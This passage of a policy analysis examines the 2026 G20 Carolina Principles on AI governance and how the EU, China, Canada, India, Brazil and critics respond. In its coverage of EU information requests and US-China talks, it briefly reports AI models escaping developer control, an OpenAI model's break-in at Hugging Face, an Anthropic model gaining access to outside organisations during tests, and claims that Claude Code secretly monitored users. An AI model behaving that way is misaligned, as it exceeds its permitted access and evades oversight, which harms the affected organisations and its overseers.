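The AI Act conflicts less than it seems to with Aim III.1, which favours existing sector-specific frameworks, because the Act relies heavily on sector regulators for enforcement. A bank's financial supervisor, for example, would normally enforce the rules on the bank's AI lending tools. The supervisor would bring the knowledge of the field that the ministers value, but it would be enforcing a list of duties that EU lawmakers also wrote for hiring, education and policing.

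For machinery, the Omnibus also moved the content of the AI requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the Omnibus's recital 42, which states that applying the machinery law and the AI Act together "might lead to overlaps" and calls for "a sectoral approach" instead. The Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. A company that makes an AI-controlled industrial robot should then find nearly all its duties in one place. The level of protection is meant to stay the same, so the EU has adopted the method in III.1 here without accepting weaker rules. Aviation authorities likewise keep control of aircraft, although the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

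The duties for the most capable models fit III.2 well because they fill a gap that sector regulators leave. The high-risk rules are easier to challenge. European law already bans discrimination in hiring, so an American critic could say that separate duties for hiring software regulate the same harm twice. A defender could answer that rejected applicants rarely learn how the software ranked them, which makes the ban hard to use. Both are partly right, since record-keeping helps enforce the ban but also adds costs for employers that never broke it.

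The Act's poorest fit is with III.3, at least on stability. A company that had prepared for August 2026 did not know for certain until the last days of July that it had another 16 months, while a competitor that had done nothing faced no penalty. Fixed new dates help, but businesses may reasonably wonder whether lawmakers will move them again. The EU is more transparent than its American hosts, whose framework for reviewing frontier models is secret. Companies can read the AI Act and challenge a fine in court.

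A government that wanted to copy the AI Act now would have more to justify than the EU, because III.2 applies directly to new regulation. It could still argue that its existing law does not "adequately" address AI. The EU did not need to make that argument, since none of the 24 aims involves a member repealing anything.

### Musk's charge and Virkkunen's reply

In Chapel Hill, Kratsios asked Elon Musk what foreign governments should and should not do. Musk wanted new things to be "default legal". He said that in the EU "the regulation level is extraordinarily high, and things are generally default illegal", and that this slows new technology down.

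Musk's complaint is mostly wrong as a description of the AI Act. A company can launch an ordinary AI product in Europe without asking for permission, and a chatbot's maker mainly has to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Only the prohibited practices are illegal from the start. The high-risk rules, which do not yet apply, come closer to his description because they will require a company to complete a list of checks before selling its product. His complaint fits cars better, since European authorities approve each new type of car before sale, while American carmakers certify their own.

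Musk also has a stake in the matter because the Commission has been investigating Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed the investigation in January with Grobe (2026), in *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules*. Others also see drawbacks in European regulation. In June, EU regulators were refusing to relax their rules after Apple decided not to roll out its new Siri AI, and they blamed the company, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Whoever was to blame, users went without the product, the kind of loss the ministers had in mind in their aim on opportunity cost.

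Virkkunen did not see the contrast as "black and white", and pointed to hundreds of American state rules in addition to the court cases. She said the main difference is that Europe regulates in advance. AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (2026) also reports that she played down the gap. She did not defend every European rule, and said the EU had to become "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses.

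The Next Web tested Virkkunen's claim against a recent American case. In August, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The settlement costs Meta $12.19 billion over ten years. It goes far beyond a light touch and supports her view that American companies face serious legal limits. But it concerns social media, not AI, and came only after teenagers had used the products for years.

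The American protections are also less secure than she implied. Congress may override state AI laws, and a settlement binds only the company that signed it. The two systems seem to be converging on some of the same concerns, but developers in the United States may not learn their duties until a court rules, while those in Europe know them beforehand.

Speaking about the recent attacks by AI models that had escaped their developers' control, Virkkunen also told Bloomberg that governments should "work together" on how they "prepare for these kind of risks", according to its report in The Star. The principles hardly cover such risks. In aim III.9, the ministers promote voluntary cooperation and the sharing of good practice, mainly to help countries develop and adopt technology. A government could use this aim to share warnings about a dangerous model, but the ministers do not mention incidents.

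### The letters to AI companies

On 1 September, the first day of the Chapel Hill meeting, the Commission said it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It looked as if the Commission had begun to enforce the EU's law while the meeting's hosts were arguing for restraint. The Next Web dated the letters to that day.

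*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, dates the letters to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the letters had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission therefore used its new powers nine days before the EU endorsed the principles, so it probably did not time the letters as a reply to the Americans.

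Accounts differ on what the 30 companies had to answer. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Virkkunen, gives the figure of more than 30 only for the copyright questions and describes separate security questions for some of the most advanced developers. Mätzler also writes that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The copyright questions therefore most likely went to all of the companies, and the detailed security questions to a smaller group.

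The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries.

Such a request is an early step and may not lead to a formal investigation, but companies must answer it. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to reply.

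In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those from August, so she was probably describing the same letters.

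Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a model it used only internally. The Commission could more easily make a case over any model involved that OpenAI also sold in Europe. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, which suggests the company thought the law might apply. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU has the same regulatory gap as the United States at the stage where these models escaped.

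### A European plan for testing before release

Virkkunen told Axios that the EU is also working on a "blueprint" for testing models before deployment and giving trusted partners early access. She said the Commission was discussing this with its G7 partners. The plan sounds much like the American 30-day review.

Europe has a practical reason to want its own arrangement. After the June restriction on Anthropic's models, European banks and power companies cannot assume they will get a model in time to use it to find their own weaknesses. The AI Act helps only a little. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk threshold. This may give officials some warning before release, but the developer does not have to wait for them to test the model.

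Virkkunen did not say whether the tests would be voluntary, how long they would take or what would happen to a model that did badly. The Carolina Principles would allow voluntary or compulsory tests, but compulsory ones would be much closer to the approval process that Sacks attacked.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

The endorsement came during a longer dispute over European regulation of American technology companies. Bloomberg reported after the meeting that the Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease digital rules that the largest of these companies oppose. In November 2025, Lutnick told EU trade ministers in Brussels that a more balanced approach to digital rules would help settle the dispute over American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Two months later, Virkkunen told Grobe that the two sides should treat their differences with respect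 and avoid confrontation over them.

It is hard to tell how much effect the pressure has had. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in the same month as Lutnick's visit, and American companies wanted the delay to the high-risk rules. But European companies wanted it too, and the missing standards were a real obstacle. The EU would also have had little reason to strengthen the AI Office in the same law if it had mainly been trying to please Washington.

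The Commission has also kept enforcing its rules against American companies. On 31 August, two days before the endorsement, it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI has four months to comply with the stricter duties. Because the text it endorsed was non-binding, the EU could show goodwill to the Americans and still enforce its own rules.

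Europeans are also pressing the Commission in the other direction. Two weeks after the Chapel Hill meeting, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether the EU could keep Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's pledge to curtail AI. In November, EU leaders discussed how to build up Europe's AI industry and deal with the technology's dangers, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). The information requests have cost the companies little so far. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would give the Trump administration a much stronger reason to retaliate.

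## Where China, Canada and other members still disagree

China supported the Carolina Principles in the same week that its objections derailed a statement by G20 finance ministers, as Brown reported in *China's objections derail G20 finance statement* (2026). China was evidently willing to object that week, so it probably saw little in the principles that could hurt it.

G20 members also agreed on little a month later. Their trade ministers met in Milwaukee to discuss industrial overcapacity, forced labour and tariff rules, but issued only a statement against using food as a weapon, according to *China upholds principles, promotes dialogue at G20 trade ministers' meeting* (张, 2026).

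### What Chinese officials said in Chapel Hill

China's science minister, Yin Hejun, told the meeting that new technologies bring both opportunities and challenges, and that China wants to help build AI capacity around the world and narrow the digital divide. 东方财富网's *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, adds that the meeting reached "many" points of consensus, including on AI policy principles, and mentions no Chinese reservations.

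Jiang Chenghua, the vice commerce minister, cited President Xi Jinping's call for a global AI governance framework with broad consensus, according to Yicai. Jiang wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for setting AI standards, and described open source as part of AI's nature and a way to close the digital divide. RTHK's *Premier makes AI appeal at G20 summit* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang had made a similar appeal at the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, asking G20 members for "effective governance" of AI.

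The United States takes almost the opposite position. Kratsios "totally" rejects global governance of AI, and aim II.3 of the principles favours "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led standards". Neither the principles nor the Ministerial Statement mentions the United Nations. China therefore did not get what Jiang asked for, but it did not have to drop the request, because the preamble allows "for engagement in international discussions".

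China also regulates AI more tightly at home than the United States does. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output within the state's content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice this works much like the pre-approval Sacks attacked, because companies wait for the regulator's registration before launching. The measures do not apply to research or to products the Chinese public cannot use.

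China still endorsed the principles. Its measures already exist, so it can count them among the "existing legal frameworks" in aim III.3, as the EU can with the AI Act. The call to "preserve national sovereignty" protects Chinese censorship rules as much as American deregulation. Aim III.9 also suits China because it promotes capacity building and "voluntary" cooperation and takes into account countries' different stages of technological development.

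### What Chinese commentators said

The harshest Chinese criticism came on 30 August, two days before the meeting opened, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, attacked Anthropic. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking. The post therefore carries some weight, but it is not a government statement.

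玉渊谭天's post *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026) accuses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, of secretly monitoring users and making decisions for them. It also faults the US government for shortening its planned review of frontier models and keeping it voluntary. One of the complaints has an official source, since the post recalls that China's industry ministry had named Claude Code as a security risk more than a month earlier. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

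The post also set conditions for talks between the two governments. The United States would first have to show that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The two sides would then have to agree on which dangers were real security threats and which were only technological competition.

In effect, the post criticized Washington for regulating its AI companies too lightly. Three days later, China's ministers supported an American text that sets no duties for AI companies. The two positions are compatible if China mainly wants limits on American models and freedom to set its own policy, but the text would have disappointed a government that cared most about strict safety rules.

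A column on the state portal China.com.cn on 11 September dealt with the principles directly. Its title, *"卡罗来纳原则"藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), means roughly "The 'Carolina Principles' conceal America's self-interested calculations". The portal reprinted it from Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, and its author is an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. It makes four main arguments:

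- At home, light-touch rules cut costs for the large technology companies on which the US government depends to stay ahead in AI. The administration also wanted to reassure investors before the November midterm elections, as opposition to data centres grew.
- Abroad, the United States wants to sell its "technology stack", a package of chips, servers, cloud services, models and applications. The principles supply the rules to go with it. The G20 was a useful place to promote them because it includes China, India and Brazil as well as American allies.
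- The United States asks other countries to lower barriers to AI while it keeps advanced chips from China. The columnist sums this up as spreading technology to partners and restricting competitors.
- Developing countries may find AI easier to adopt at first but then come to depend on foreign suppliers. Being able to use AI is different from having the computing power, skilled people and industry to produce it.

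The second argument is the best supported, partly because American officials say much the same. Lutnick told Axios that making the American technology stack successful worldwide was an "incredibly important part" of his job. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Rozen that increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries in the American "tech ecosystem".

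However, light rules abroad help Chinese exporters too. If Indonesia applies only its existing banking law to AI, a bank in Jakarta can adopt a Chinese model as easily as an American one. The argument about the midterms is weaker, since few voters are likely to have heard of a non-binding G20 text that officials had been drafting for months.

The warning about dependence is reasonable, but it applies to any foreign supplier, including a Chinese one. Open-weight models reduce the problem because a country can run them on its own computers, if it can get the chips. The columnist also repeats the claim that the principles avoid new AI regulators, but the published text does not support it. He or she never mentions that China's ministers had endorsed the principles nine days earlier.

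### Chips and access to models

The ministers did not address the chip controls that the columnist criticises. For years the United States has barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. On the day of the endorsement, Lutnick indicated that he saw no reason to ease these controls, according to Bloomberg's report in The Star. He had spoken with Chinese officials during the meeting and said they discussed "how we could work together".

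In the Statement's sixth pillar, on supply chains, the G20 ministers seek to address "regulatory impediments" to innovation and investment. China could argue that US chip export controls are such impediments. But the ministers do not name export controls, and they limit their list to "unnecessary" barriers. The United States would answer that its controls are necessary for national security.

Access to American models is a separate dispute, and companies impose most of the restrictions. The US briefly imposed controls on Anthropic's models in June, which Lutnick called a one-off, but no lasting US rule stopped American developers from serving Chinese customers. Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services since 2025, citing American national security. Bloomberg reports that the block does not seem to work very well.

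Chinese officials worry that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking, against their country. They also ask why China cannot use such models for ordinary purposes, according to Bloomberg's sources. The ministers in Chapel Hill encouraged members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models", but this offers China little help because it does not oblige a private company to accept a customer.

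American companies and officials complain in turn about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. It can give a developer much of a stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using it to build Kimi K3, which was released in July. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic has separately accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access its models.

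Lutnick made a milder version of the charge in Chapel Hill, telling Axios that Chinese models "study off of the large language models of America" and that a student who learns from a teacher "can't be in the lead". The comparison is not very convincing, because students sometimes overtake their teachers, and a company that saves money by learning from a rival can spend it on its own research. If Lutnick were right that Chinese models can't take the lead, the United States would also have less reason to control chips.

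### China's draft export controls

China proposed its own export controls six weeks after the endorsement. On 16 October its Commerce Ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would restrict, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that companies could still export most AI technology freely.

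Under the draft, the controls would apply if a Chinese developer installed a restricted model in a Brazilian data centre, but a Brazilian company could still use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public in open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

These exceptions keep the draft roughly in line with Jiang's praise of open source. For unpublished models, though, China would restrict installation abroad but not remote access. The Global Times columnist thought remote access would make developing countries dependent. A model on a country's own computers would give it more control.

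The controls were still a draft, but companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list took effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Like the American chip controls, the draft is compatible with the Carolina Principles, because the ministers left each government free to decide what it exports. The two largest AI powers therefore both support "voluntary technology partnerships" in aim III.9, while each decides which partnerships companies may enter.

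### From Chapel Hill to Shenzhen

The United States and China discussed the dangers of AI separately from the G20. Xi was due in Washington on 24 September, and in July Chinese officials were still asking what the AI talks before the visit would cover. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack.

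Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be. The Chinese account referred instead to keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The two descriptions could refer to the same idea, but "guardrails" could mean anything from a shared test to a ban, and each country could pursue human control in its own way.

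Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Without a text, it is unclear whether a person would have to approve each strike or only supervise the system, and neither country could easily show that the other had violated the agreement.

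It is also unclear whether the United States met the conditions in the Yuyuan Tantian post. In Trump's September accord, American developers promised to hire independent auditors. This meets a small part of the post's demand for audits, but the accord is voluntary and there is no sign that China had asked for it. Beijing may have dropped the conditions, or the account may have stated only an opening position. The talks covered a subject that the Carolina Principles leave out, but the other G20 members did not take part.

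### Canada's request for trust and safety

Before the meeting, a Canadian government spokesperson told Reuters that officials planned to attend and would urge countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety", which the American proposal did not emphasise. Canada and the United States were in a trade war at the time, so Canada had other reasons to keep some distance from the American position.

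In the preamble to the principles, the G20 ministers list the need to "build public trust" among the considerations that governments repeatedly face, and in aim III.8 they want to build it through digital literacy programmes and training. Both passages treat trust mainly as a way to get more people to use a technology. Canada's phrase could also mean that governments should make a technology safe enough to deserve trust, which usually requires rules for the companies that make it.

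The word "safety" does not appear in the principles and appears only once in the Statement, in a passage on using AI to compare countries' safety and testing data. Nobody has published Canada's proposals, so it is unknown whether its delegation asked for stronger wording and failed to get it or decided not to press the point. In November, Canada pursued the subject elsewhere by signing the Paris Call on AI safety and security.

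### India, Brazil and the African Union

Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for both information technology and commerce, led India's delegation, according to TelecomTalk, an Indian news site. India's broader position is better documented than his remarks in the negotiations. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the G20 in November 2025 that technology's opportunities and resources were becoming concentrated "in a few hands". He wanted applications to be "global" rather than merely "national", and "open-source" rather than "exclusive", according to the Embassy of India in Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit* (2025).

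India also wants its own computing capacity. In February 2026, PIB, the Indian government's press office, described open, affordable and widely accessible infrastructure as a condition for "democratising" AI. The government has budgeted about 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion) over five years for its IndiaAI Mission, which is meant to widen access to computing, data and models. This is a serious programme for a developing country, but its budget is small compared with what the largest American companies spend on data centres.

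While Prasada was in Chapel Hill, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, sought investment and wider access to advanced technologies at the G20 finance meeting in Asheville, according to IANS's *In North Carolina, India pushes global investment partnerships* (2026). The Americans were keen to offer some of that access. Lutnick called India an "extraordinary opportunity" and said the two countries were working together "to try to build that AI stack", IANS reports.

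American chips could help India build its own models sooner, but they could also leave it reliant on a supplier whose government cut off foreign users in June. The outcome depends on the terms, such as who owns the data centres and whether Indian developers can keep and modify the models. The G20 ministers did not address those terms.

Brazil's delegation met Jiang in Chapel Hill but does not seem to have published its own statement on the principles. Brazil's later actions suggest different priorities from the American ones. On 16 November, at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye, it joined the Antalya Pledge on AI, which aims to balance innovation with environmental protection and jobs, according to Máximo (2026), in *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável e empregos*. The Carolina Principles have no environmental aim. Brazil can support both texts, since they do not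 appear to conflict.

Brazil, India and China also belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Its communications ministers met in Pune, India, shortly before the Chapel Hill meeting and discussed AI, unequal internet access and technological sovereignty. According to *BRICS avança em cooperação sobre inteligência artificial, conectividade e segurança digital* (Lobato, 2026), the meeting ended with a declaration by the Indian chair, a form the group uses when it lacks enough consensus for a joint text. Emerging economies therefore did not arrive in North Carolina with a common alternative to the American proposal, though the dispute in Pune may have had nothing to do with AI.

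The African Union's view of the principles is unknown, because no account of the meeting seems to mention its delegation. The closest available African text comes from South Africa, which was almost certainly absent from Chapel Hill. G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from the AI task force that South Africa led, recognised the need for "meaningful participation of all nations" in shaping AI. However, it is the chair's summary of a G20 meeting and does not represent the African Union's view.

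### Wording that covers the differences

The ministers dealt with many of these disagreements by choosing phrases that governments can interpret in different ways. The readings below are possible ones, which no government has necessarily adopted:

| Wording | Where it appears | A government that wants open markets could read it as | A government building its own industry could read it as |
|---|---|---|---|
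| "strengthening domestic technological capabilities" | Pillar 1, with similar words in III.9 | Hosting foreign chips and models in local data centres | Developing its own chips and models |
| "technology transfer requirements not on a voluntary basis" | Pillar 6 | A foreign company should not have to share technology to enter a market | A transfer is voluntary if the company signed the contract |
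| "unnecessary data localization mandates" | Pillar 6 | Most such mandates should go | Its own mandate is necessary |
| "access to secure and trustworthy AI models" | Pillar 5 | Countries should admit foreign models | It may keep out models it does not trust |
| "international standards in standards development organizations" | III.4 | Standards from industry-led bodies | Standards from United Nations bodies |

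A data localization mandate requires companies to store certain data inside the country. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and other important data in China. Foreign cloud companies have to build or rent servers locally, which adds cost but makes it easier for local authorities to access the data. Under Pillar 6, China would only have to consider whether its mandate was "unnecessary", and the ministers did not assign anyone else to decide.

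Technology transfer was harder to settle with one adjective, because companies with advanced technology dislike having to hand it to a local partner, while countries without it often want more of it to reach them. The ministers treat compulsory transfer as a barrier to remove. They offer countries seeking technology voluntary partnerships and capacity building, including help for developing countries with running intellectual property systems. Shadaev, the Russian minister, had claimed credit for an aim of removing barriers to technology transfer, but the closest wording in the Statement instead describes requirements to transfer technology as the barrier.

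The texts contain even less on computing power. In III.7 the ministers support "accessible" infrastructure for emerging technologies, and in the Statement they list high-performance computing among the things public services need to adopt AI. They do not promise chips, money or shared data centres to members that lack them. India and the United States can both cite III.7, India when it asks for better access to American chips and the United States when it offers to sell them.

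## Reactions, criticism and the record of G20 promises

American business groups welcomed the agreement in Chapel Hill, and few people outside government criticised it by name. Most critics in the press were responding to the American position on AI, which goes further than the Carolina Principles. Their objection that the text is too vague to matter is the easiest to test, because researchers have scored how well G20 members keep their promises since 2008.

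### Supporters

The US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, responded on the day of the endorsement. In *U.S. Chamber Welcomes G20 Ministerial Focus on Innovation and Prosperity* (2026), its chief policy officer, Neil Bradley, commended Lutnick and Kratsios for building consensus and called for "sensible regulatory frameworks". He did not mention the Carolina Principles. The Chamber was hardly neutral, since it hosted the B20, the G20's official business forum, that year.

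Two days later, Trump praised the agreement on social media as "SMART Rules and Standards, NOT more Regulation". Bolt (2026) went further in *President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, calling it a "policy of non-regulation". Both summaries overstate what the ministers agreed, because aim III.2 provides for new regulation. Bolt also quotes the economist Milton Friedman's argument that great achievements have not come from government offices. This argument fits the principles poorly, because under many of the 24 aims governments would pay for research, buy new products or build test facilities.

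### Few named critics

Bama Athreya is one of the few civil-society writers to have criticised the principles themselves. In *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance*, published on 5 December 2026, she called them weak and wrote that they "entirely fail to address harms". She also objected that they are voluntary and put governments at the service of private investment. She wants binding laws with penalties, and hopes for more from the British presidency in 2027 and the South Korean one in 2028.

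TechRepublic and the Global Times columnist also criticised the agreement after the endorsement. No prominent AI researcher or legal scholar seems to have published a critique of it, perhaps because they thought a non-binding text was not worth the effort. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Tells G20 Governments to Back Off From Regulating AI*, which appeared the day before the endorsement, attributes its objections only to "critics".

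Many of the same kinds of people were campaigning for stronger oversight elsewhere. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares four open letters on AI governance:

| Letter | Month in 2026 | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | July | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies |
| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators | September | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil-society representatives |
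| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance | October | 84 academics, civil-society groups and technical experts, mostly from developing countries |
| Trust Needs Evidence | October | 141 academics, civil-society leaders, company staff and officials |

All four call for independent oversight of AI. Pielemeier describes them as responses to the pace and risks of AI development. They are evidence that many experts want more than light-touch governance, but they don't establish that the signatories oppose the Carolina Principles.

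### The companies' influence

Athreya wrote that officials pressed G20 delegates to "bend the knee" to Musk, Altman and other executives. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, more mildly called the guest list unusual for a meeting of governments. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* observed that the American position closely matches the interests of the country's big AI companies.

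Businesses could also formally recommend policies to governments through the B20's task forces. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Business Leaders from Citadel, Dow, GE Vernova and Amazon* (2026), leaders from those four companies chaired the task forces, which focused particularly on removing barriers to investment. Amazon sells AI services and would benefit directly from lighter rules.

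The executives' speeches cannot have shaped the principles much, because Kratsios said on the opening day that officials had already finished the text. Companies could have lobbied during the months of drafting, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the drafts. The Trump administration had opposed strict AI rules since at least the Paris summit in February 2025, so companies did not need to persuade it.

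The executives also didn't all want the same thing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the ministers to establish safety testing for AI, TechRadar reports, but the principles don't include this aim. The technology industry also failed to get a rule on data mining into the Ministerial Statement. The complaint about influence is therefore fair about who got to speak to the ministers, but it is unproven that this access explains what they adopted.

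### The neglected risks

Most of the harms Athreya describes are already happening. She writes that AI lending tools routinely give women much lower credit limits than men with similar finances, and that AI adds to bias in hiring and pay. She also cites an International Labour Organization finding that mostly female occupations are twice as likely to be exposed to generative AI as mostly male ones.

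Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers that frontier AI poses financial and cyber risks that can easily spread across borders, according to Gizmodo. Bailey is the governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system.

Defenders of the Chapel Hill texts can point out that the Ministerial Statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce includes the words "protecting our peoples from risks." They can also argue that different ministers handle different risks. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that the finance ministers backed investment in AI but also called for responsible innovation and financial stability.

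That reply works fairly well for biased lending. Many countries already ban discrimination by lenders, and under aim III.1 a banking regulator would apply that ban to an AI tool as it would to a human loan officer. Athreya can still object that applicants may never find out how the tool treated them, and the ministers do not ask lenders to tell them.

The reply is weaker for harms that older laws did not anticipate, such as apps that make fake nude images of real people. Minnesota passed a law against these apps, but a federal court blocked it after Musk's company xAI sued. Aim III.2 would let a government write a new rule for such a gap, as the EU has done, but the principles don't recommend doing so. The ministers do ask for risk management when companies test products under relaxed rules, so Athreya slightly overstates the case in writing that the principles fail "entirely" to address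 harms. Once a product is on sale, the principles leave protecting people almost wholly to national law.

### Huang's advice and preparing for harm

Jensen Huang of Nvidia advised governments in Chapel Hill to regulate actual harm, not "theoretical and hypothetical harm". A good argument for this is that people are often wrong about how a technology will go wrong, so a rule against an imagined danger is sure to impose a burden but may bring no benefit. After a real accident, investigators can find the cause and write a rule that addresses it. Huang also has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and earns more when they build faster.

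Critics can answer that waiting is a poor policy for irreversible harm. Huang's distinction also leaves out dangers that have been measured but have not yet hurt anyone. Suppose testers find that a new model can break into a copy of a bank's payment system and transfer money. The harm is not actual, because nobody has lost anything, but it is no longer a guess. If the bank supervisor waits for the first theft, customers will lose their money and the supervisor will learn little that the test had not already shown.

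By contrast, a supervisor has nothing specific to fix when someone makes a general prediction that AI will one day cause a banking crisis. Huang's advice makes sense in that case. It also allows more regulation than it first appears to, because hypothetical harms keep becoming actual ones. A rule on how developers contain models during tests would now meet his standard because of the Hugging Face break-in.

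The principles give little support to officials who want to prepare, but they do not prevent preparation. The ministers tell regulators to consider the downsides of delay and do not mention those of being unprepared. However, Aim III.2 does not require that anyone be hurt before a government writes a new rule, and much preparation isn't regulation. A government can hire experts, rehearse its response to a cyberattack or pay for testing laboratories without limiting what companies may do. Aim II.3, on facilities for real-world tests, could even help with the laboratories. The criticism therefore applies more to Huang's speech than to the principles.

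### How often G20 members keep their promises

If G20 members usually ignored what they had agreed, there would be little reason to care about the wording of the principles. The G20 Research Group has checked their record since the first leaders' summit in 2008. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, describe the method:

1. The researchers list every commitment in the leaders' declaration. They found 174 in the one from Rio.
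2. They choose a small number to assess, 13 in this case. These have to be important, measurable and possible to carry out at least partly within a year.
3. They search public sources for what each member did, and give it +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite.
4. They average the scores and convert them to a percentage, which is 50 × (score + 1).

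The percentages are easy to misread. A government that only partly kept every promise would average 0, which converts to 50 percent. An average of 70 percent, or +0.40, could mean that members fully kept 70 percent of their promises and broke the rest, or that they fully kept 40 percent and partly kept the others.

Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, gives the long-run figures. Kirton directs the research group.

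| What the researchers scored | Average compliance | Number of commitments assessed |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, 2008 to 2024 | 71% | 447 |
| Digital policy, 2008 to 2024 | 75% | 19 |
| Rio summit, all members | 70% | 13 |
| Rio summit, best members (Brazil and the EU) | 92% | 13 |
| Rio summit, United States | 27% | 13 |

The United States came last, fully keeping two of the 13 promises, partly keeping three and failing on eight. President Biden had agreed to them in November 2024, two months before Trump took office, and several concerned subjects that Trump cares little for, such as biodiversity and gender equality. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether Trump's administration will follow principles it wrote itself. But it shows how quickly a change of government can undo a G20 promise, and a different American president could drop the Carolina Principles just as quickly.

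The Rio promise closest to the subject of the principles was on digital platforms. The leaders stressed the need for platforms' "transparency and responsibility", in line with applicable law, and said they would work with the companies on this. The G20 Research Group scored 13 members as fully compliant, seven as partly compliant and one, Mexico, as non-compliant. The average score was +0.57, equivalent to 79 percent.

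That is a good result for a loosely worded promise, but China and the EU both received full marks while regulating platforms very differently. Members can keep a promise this broad without making their policies any more alike. The same would probably happen with the Carolina Principles. Members could score well on sandboxes or digital literacy courses, which many already have, and still disagree as much as before about frontier models.

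The method has other limits:

- The researchers do not estimate what a government would have done without the promise. The EU already had its Digital Services Act before the Rio summit.
- They have assessed only about one in eight of the 3,656 commitments that leaders made between 2008 and 2024. By choosing measurable ones, they leave out many of the vaguest, so the average may flatter the G20.
- They rely on public information, which may favour governments that publicise what they do.
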